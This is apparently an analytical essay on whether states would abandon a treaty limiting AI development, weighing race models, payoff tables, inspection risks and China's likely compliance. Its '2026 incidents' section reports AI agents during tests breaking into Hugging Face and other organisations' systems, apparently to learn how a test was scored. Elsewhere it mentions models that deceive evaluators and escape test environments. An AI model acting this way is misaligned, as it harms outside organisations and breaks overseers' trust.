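Suppose each new generation of models takes a month to build and two weeks to test. Six generations take nine months with testing and six months without it. If AI speeds up research so that each generation takes a week to build, two weeks of testing triples the total time. So the faster the research goes, the larger the share of time a state can save by skipping the tests. It could let AI do the testing as well, but it would then be relying on AI to judge whether AI was safe.

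Safety research also uses chips. If a state uses a fifth of its computing power for safety research, and the speed of other research is proportional to the computing power that remains, a six-month sprint takes seven and a half months. Rendall and colleagues add that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

Haste could be more dangerous for a state leaving a treaty because it might skip the intermediate model sizes. The state in the opening example went straight from models trained under the cap to a training run a hundred times larger. Engineers who increased the size gradually might notice a problem while the model was still too weak to do much harm. But if the treaty had allowed safety research on the permitted models, the state might start with better safety methods than any company has today.

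### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety in a race between teams. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

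A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity* toward that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team lowers its safety until the extra risk outweighs the better chance of winning.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, calculated from the safety levels they choose in the model.

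| What each team knows | Skill varies from 0 to 1 | Skill varies from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

The risk is lower in the right-hand column because skill matters more there, so a team is less likely to win just by cutting corners. Less enmity also lowers the risk, while extra teams usually raise it. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, the 0 per cent in the right-hand column rises to 60 per cent.

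In these examples, knowing how skilled the teams are makes the race more dangerous. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. If neither team knows how skilled anyone is, neither can tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck and find that openness can then make a race safer. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting safety, and a state that sees it is far behind may stop competing. Secrecy is safer only when a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory, because two states that discover they are evenly matched would then cut safety drastically.

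Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

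A treaty with good inspections could leave rivals in a more dangerous position, because they might have similar models, and know it, on the day one of them left. If progress were so fast that a lead of a few weeks would decide the race, both would be strongly tempted to neglect safety.

A counter-sprint could make both sides even less careful. In a version of the model where the loser's tests are dangerous too, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states invest less in safety. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions, but they now remove only part of the danger.

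These models can't be used to estimate how likely a real disaster is. The teams in them choose their safety level once, whereas a government could slow down after a warning or try to negotiate a joint halt.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several laboratories acted outside the limits their developers had set. The most serious known case came in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

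OpenAI then paused part of its training in August and announced a wider pause in September. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The incidents are good evidence that leading developers can't yet reliably keep capable agents within their instructions, even when a failure could drive away customers and lead regulators to intervene. They also suggest that a developer may be slow to notice such a failure. About a week passed after the Hugging Face attack ended before OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible.

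But none of these agents came close to taking over a country, and the companies could still shut them down. Breaking rules to do well on a test is also different from pursuing power in general, although a much more capable system could do great harm for either reason.

The pauses show that a developer will sometimes give up progress for safety when the problem is visible. They are weaker evidence of how a government would act in a sprint. At ten times the usual pace, a government that paused for two weeks would give up almost five months of ordinary progress. If it thought its survival depended on finishing first, it might prefer to fix the fault while training continued. It could also keep an incident secret more easily than a company could, so its rivals might not learn how dangerous the race had become.

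### When a 20 per cent risk is enough

Suppose a state values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 100 if it becomes dominant
- 70 if the treaty holds
- 20 if its rival becomes dominant
- −100 if anyone loses control of their AI and causes a catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one state sprints and 30 per cent if both do, because either could lose control and both hurry more. If they avoid catastrophe, a state that sprinted alone becomes dominant, while two that both sprinted each have an even chance of dominance. The table shows what the state can expect.

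| | Rival stays in the treaty | Rival sprints |
|---|---|---|
| State stays | 70 | −4 |
| State sprints | 60 | 12 |

If the rival stays, sprinting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, less than the 70 from keeping to the treaty, so the danger of losing control is enough to deter the state.

If the rival sprints, the state faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it does nothing. Sprinting too would raise that risk to 30 per cent but give the state a chance of winning, so it becomes the better choice. Both states would still much prefer that neither sprinted.

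Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a *trust dilemma*. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could last even if inspections were far from perfect. In the example, the state should stay unless it thinks the chance that its rival will sprint is above 38 per cent.

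The danger deters an open exit more strongly if the rival is sure to respond, because the state then compares 70 with 12 instead of 60. But as in Gan's model, the threat to respond stops being believable if a race is too dangerous, which here means two sprints have more than a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar difference in a model where racing has a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. "Pausing" in their model means slowing down enough to remove that risk, so a state that pauses can still finish first. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their equations give these results:

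- If the rival pauses, a state should pause once it considers catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.
- If the rival races, it should pause only if it considers catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad.

When the states are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the two figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

### Leaders who doubt the danger

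Whether the danger deters a government depends on how large the government believes it is. In the example, a leader who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent instead of 20 would expect a payoff of 80 from sprinting alone, and would leave the treaty even if the rival was certain to stay. The leader would do the same at any estimate below 15 per cent. No expert can measure the risk accurately enough to say whether it is above or below 15 per cent.

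Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never seen superintelligence to be inclined to dismiss it as science fiction. If AI models behaved well for years under the treaty, officials might also wrongly assume that much stronger models would behave well. Rendall and colleagues compare this to how a long period without nuclear war has made people trust deterrence.

A government might accept that the danger is real but believe its own project is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own engineers have a 10 per cent chance of losing control and its rival's have a 30 per cent chance, the danger becomes a reason to finish first. The rival may also believe that its own project is the safer one.

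Some leaders might accept even a high risk of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk rather than fall behind. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive. But a leader who wanted to dominate other countries, or who expected to lose office if the rival pulled ahead, might care less about such a catastrophe.

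Only one government has to misjudge the risk. If five governments could sprint, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating the danger, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one did. Researchers call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

The first atomic test is a partial precedent. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them worried until after the test, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The United States had begun the project because it feared a German bomb, yet it carried out the test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The case shows that a government can accept a small risk to everyone even after the original race is over. It is weaker evidence of how leaders would respond to a risk of 20 per cent.

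### Spending a lead on safety

A lead can also let a state be more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead on safety work when AI began improving very quickly. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not start a war first and that the American government would choose to spend the time on safety.

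Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the argument some support. When both teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose total safety would delay a project by 12 months. At an enmity of 1, a leader six months ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With a three-month lead, the chance is 75 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader six months ahead chooses total safety.

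A lead also helps in Roussel and colleagues' model. A state with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides take equal care still has a 62 per cent chance if it pauses while its rival races. It should pause if it considers catastrophe at least about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, whereas a state level with its rival should pause only if that ratio is at least 8.9. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models similar races, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so a cautious leader facing that kind of rival would have more time.

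Nobody knows how long the safety work would take, so nobody knows whether a lead of months is enough. AI Futures Project's Plan A sets aside five years for it, ten times as long as a six-month lead. During a sprint, AI systems might do five years of safety research in six months. But the state would have to trust those systems before it had finished working out how to make AI trustworthy, and people would still need to check some of the work.

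The state would also have to know how large its lead was. If it thought it was six months ahead but was really only three, a four-month slowdown would put it behind. In a secret race, it could easily make that mistake.

The more of its lead a state spends making its AI safe, the less time it has to use that AI to gain dominance. If it spends four months of a six-month lead on safety, it has two months left.

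Katzke and Futerman also argue that a rival that still expects to win the race has less reason to attack. A close race is therefore the least likely to provoke an attack, but it leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

The treaty already gives a state and its rivals more time to work on safety. Leaving to gain more time would make sense only if the state expected the treaty to collapse soon anyway, or strongly suspected that someone else was already rushing to develop AI in secret.

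## Who gains more from leaving, the leader or the follower?

A government thinking of leaving the treaty has to weigh its chance of dominance against everything that leaving would cost. It should leave if:

chance of a decisive sprint × value of dominance − expected retaliation − lost benefits − accident risk > value of staying

Each term is a change from a treaty that holds, which counts as zero.

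- *Chance of a decisive sprint*: the chance that the state ends up dominant and still controls its AI.
- *Value of dominance*: how much better dominance would be than a treaty that holds.
- *Expected retaliation*: the harm from sanctions, sabotage or attack, weighted by how likely each is, plus the danger that the rival restarts its own programme and wins.
- *Lost benefits*: other states' restraint, trade, and a reputation for keeping agreements.
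- *Accident risk*: the chance of losing control of the AI, multiplied by the harm.
- *Value of staying*: zero, minus the chance that the rival leaves first multiplied by the harm that would do.

Some consequences of leaving are hard to estimate even roughly. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if they can't lock one another's chips, but is unsure how much a good reputation would matter once some countries had advanced AI and others did not. A state might also expect little retaliation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, complains that the US government usually avoids acting on other countries' violations to protect the arms-control process. An open exit, however, would be harder to overlook than a disputed violation.

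The table shows a worked example for each state, using invented numbers. Takeoff is fast, but the other state has time to respond. Dominance is worth 100, and being dominated or suffering a catastrophe is worth −100. Each state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will leave first.

| Term | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive sprint × value of dominance | 40% × 100 = 40 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
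| Expected retaliation | −15 | −30 |
| Lost benefits | −10 | −10 |
| Accident risk | −10 | −10 |
| **Value of leaving** | **5** | **−40** |
| **Value of staying** | **−4** | **−10** |

The follower would face more retaliation for leaving than the leader would, because the leader would probably win the race that followed. Staying is also worse for the follower, because a sprint by the leader would endanger the follower more than a sprint by the follower would endanger the leader. With these numbers, the leader should leave and the follower should stay. The leader would choose to stay if it thought its chance of a decisive sprint was below 31 per cent.

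### The leader's choice

A leader may want to leave because the treaty's limits shrink its lead. If the treaty caps only computing power, a follower whose models are below the cap can legally scale up to it, while the leader can't use its extra chips for a larger training run. The MIRI draft also includes a research ban, but Scher and colleagues concede that it would still give up the American lead. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any enforceable limits because, it argues, other countries would use America's restraint to catch up or overtake it.

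A leader with far more chips can also expect to win an open race. Aarne and Petrie consider a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning. They set the value of the treaty at 1 and of victory at 1.5. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the treaty. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.96 and the leader would prefer the treaty.

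The leader's best reason to stay is that it is already ahead. It probably has the larger economy and the better models among those the treaty permits, so dominance would improve its position less than the follower's. It also has the most to lose if its exit leads others to leave, since rivals that had accepted second place under the treaty might join forces against it.

### The follower's choice

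A follower may see the limits as a way to keep it in second place. If all states must stop at the same level, the one with more chips can still run more copies of its models and earn more from them. A follower that expects to lose an open race might think a surprise exit is its only way to reach first place. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

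In the example, resentment at being second would not justify leaving. Even if it led the follower to value dominance at 200 instead of 100, leaving would still be worth −30, because the follower's chance of success is only 10 per cent. It needs a better chance, which it could get by preparing in secret or by leaving when its rival was slow to react. It might also settle for a gain that the formula leaves out, such as drawing level with the leader and then negotiating a better treaty.

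The follower's main reason to stay is that an open race favours its rival. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state with a 20 per cent chance of winning gets a payoff of only 0.27 from a race, compared with 1 from the treaty. It could therefore make concessions in return for the leader's cooperation and still be better off. The leader needs just over 0.08 more to prefer the treaty, which the follower might provide through better trade terms or by accepting a smaller share of the permitted chips. Aarne and Petrie admit that their model makes races look worse than they are, because it treats losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe.

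### Slowing the race or stopping it

The follower gains more from leaving in Roussel and colleagues' model. For example, if the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides pause, their equations imply that racing alone raises that chance to 97 per cent. If the follower races alone, its chance rises from 12 per cent to 38 per cent, a gain almost three times as large.

The leader should therefore pause if the follower does, however mild a catastrophe would be. The follower should race against a pausing leader unless it considers catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when a cautious leader pauses and the follower takes the chance to overtake it.

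This differs from the earlier example because the two agreements have different effects. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that slows down for safety will probably still finish first, so the follower should be more tempted to leave when limits only slow the race. A treaty that stops everyone short of superintelligence takes that victory away, and the leader can get it back only by leaving, so the leader should be more tempted under that kind of treaty.

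### Fast or slow takeoff, long or short windows

The next table extends the first example. A slow takeoff halves the accident risk to 5. If other states have only a short time to respond, expected retaliation falls to 10 for either state. The chances of a decisive sprint are again invented.

| Takeoff | Response window | Leader's chance | Leader: leave / stay | Follower's chance | Follower: leave / stay | Who should leave? |
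|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Long | 5% | −25 / −1 | 2% | −43 / −2 | Neither |
| Slow | Short | 15% | −10 / −3 | 10% | −15 / −4 | Neither |
| Fast | Long | 40% | 5 / −4 | 10% | −40 / −10 | The leader |
| Fast | Short | 60% | 30 / −11 | 45% | 15 / −14 | Both |

Here, the leader's decision to leave depends mainly on takeoff speed, because its lead can keep growing even if the follower restarts AI development. The follower gains from leaving only if takeoff is fast and the leader is slow to respond. A treaty that gave other states more time to respond would therefore deter the follower from leaving more than it would deter the leader.

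When both states have reason to leave, staying is even worse than the table shows. The table assumes that each state sees only a 20 per cent chance of the other leaving first, but each could work out that the other wants to leave.

### Who wants to be warned?

A less ambitious agreement would only give each side warning. Daley imagines the United States and China declaring every training run above a certain size and letting a joint body monitor it, without limiting how much they train.

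Daley thinks such a deal could appeal to both the leader and the follower only if they expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. If a large lead might last, only the follower has a clear reason to agree, so a deal is easier to reach when a head start matters less.

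But a leader that fears a surprise might also want warning. In the table, lengthening the response window during a fast takeoff lowers the value of leaving by 25 for the leader and by 55 for the follower. The leader would give up part of its own chance of dominance to make the follower's exit very unattractive. Whether it accepted a longer window would depend on whether it cared more about sprinting or about preventing a rival from sprinting.

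### When inspections are a threat

Inspectors can learn things that would help in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learned to attack or out-arm the other. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

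One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. Because the inspections were incomplete, they never convinced the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

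In their model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however fast the state could arm and however slowly its rival would respond. With perfect inspections, the rival would learn of a breakout at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Until then, both sides would save the cost of an arms race. A large temptation to cheat therefore doesn't rule out a treaty by itself, but it does mean inspectors have to see more.

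A country would find it hard to show inspectors of its AI work only what they need to see. Daley points out that one data centre may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A rival could learn from records of chip use how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. A leader would worry most about inspectors learning its methods, which could help the follower catch up. A follower might worry more about showing a stronger rival which sites to sabotage.

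Limiting what inspectors can see leaves doubt about compliance, and a treaty's opponents can use that doubt to demand more access. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

Ferguson (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*. He thinks inspections would encourage espionage and that neither the United States nor China is likely to accept limits on the race to superintelligence. He has investments in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, which such limits could hurt.

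The danger from inspections could also affect how a state leaves. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can cheat while inspectors are present or shut them out before arming. Shutting them out alerts the rival immediately, but stops it from getting fresh information for an attack. A state that feared a strike more than early detection might therefore prefer an open exit to secret cheating. Shutting inspectors out would help less with AI, because they would already know where the data centres were.

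### Would China sign in order to cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy journal, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because China would break the rules while American courts made American companies obey them, and because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down. They recommend that the United States go as fast as possible and deny China the technology.

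Their evidence is mostly indirect:

- They accuse China of taking the benefits of trade agreements and avoiding the obligations.
- Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the other parties lacked the will to stop it.
- The Soviet Union had a poor record of complying with arms control.
- Smugglers and cloud services have given Chinese buyers access to restricted American chips.

The trade record is the only item about promises China itself made, and breaking a trade rule is much less dangerous than breaking a treaty on superintelligence. Germany and the Soviet Union show that states sometimes sign treaties and cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, but that convention had no inspections. The smuggling broke American export rules, which China never agreed to follow. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's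 AI model, wrote most of the part of the article about the smuggling.

Their argument about slowing the leader is stronger because it doesn't depend on China cheating. A follower below the cap could keep every rule and still gain on a leader that had stopped. States also commonly want an advantage from treaties. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration sought both stability and advantage in negotiating the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A state that joined for advantage might keep the rules for as long as they gave it one.

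China Daily called the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), thought China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. This is weak evidence against Dodge and Hochberg, since Beijing should have welcomed the calls if it saw limits mainly as a trap for the United States. The evidence is weak because Anthropic's Dario Amodei had combined his call with a demand for tighter controls on Chinese developers, and China might react differently to equal limits.

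China would have several reasons to keep such limits. It has fewer chips, so it would probably lose an open race. It also has reason to fear American models. In September, its state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A cap would protect China from stronger versions, but if China were caught cheating, the United States would start building them again.

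Chinese officials are also taking loss of control more seriously. A policy issued in May names it as a risk of AI agents, and the government is drafting a mandatory safety standard for them. China's latest AI safety framework warns of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators and escape from test environments. But the framework is guidance, not binding law, as Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but did not call for slowing down.

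None of this shows that China would accept a cap. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable. China agreed in 2024 to keep nuclear decisions in human hands, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says China is much less likely to agree to safety measures that constrain its own AI development.

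The evidence is too thin to predict whether China would comply, but it does little to support the claim that China would sign in order to cheat. Doubts about compliance also apply to the United States. American courts might stop a company from secretly breaking the rules, but they would probably not stop a president from openly leaving the treaty, as the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. China might therefore worry more about a sudden American exit, while the United States might worry more about hidden Chinese training.

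### Leaving because of what the rival believes

Governments would have to rely on their own estimates, which could be badly wrong. In the first example, the leader leaves because it thinks its sprint has a 40 per cent chance of being decisive. If the real chance is 20 per cent, leaving is worth −15, and the leader has wrecked a treaty it should have kept. Leaving would harm other states whether or not the leader's estimate was right.

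A state might also leave because it expects its rival to leave first, even if it doubts that its own sprint would succeed. With a slow takeoff and a short response window, neither state in the table should leave. The leader thinks its own sprint has only a 15 per cent chance of success, and leaving is worth −10. Suppose it then learns that the follower's generals believe a short lead would be decisive. If the follower sprints first, the leader faces a 10 per cent chance of being dominated and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 15. The leader does better to leave first if it is more than two-thirds sure that the follower will leave.

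By the same reasoning, the follower should leave first if it is more than three-quarters sure that the leader will leave. A leader that starts preparing to leave, perhaps only as a precaution, could make the follower that sure. The treaty could then collapse even though neither government had become more optimistic about its own sprint.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Inspections can show that a rival has not started training, but they reveal much less about whether it plans to leave the treaty next month.

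Some beliefs could make governments less likely to leave the treaty. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, which would make a moratorium easier to sustain. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes, but these began as early as 2023 and did not stop the race. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect AI to reach human level but think less about AI far beyond it. If China's leaders share that view, they may see less reason to rush for a decisive lead. They may also underestimate how strongly such a lead could tempt Washington.
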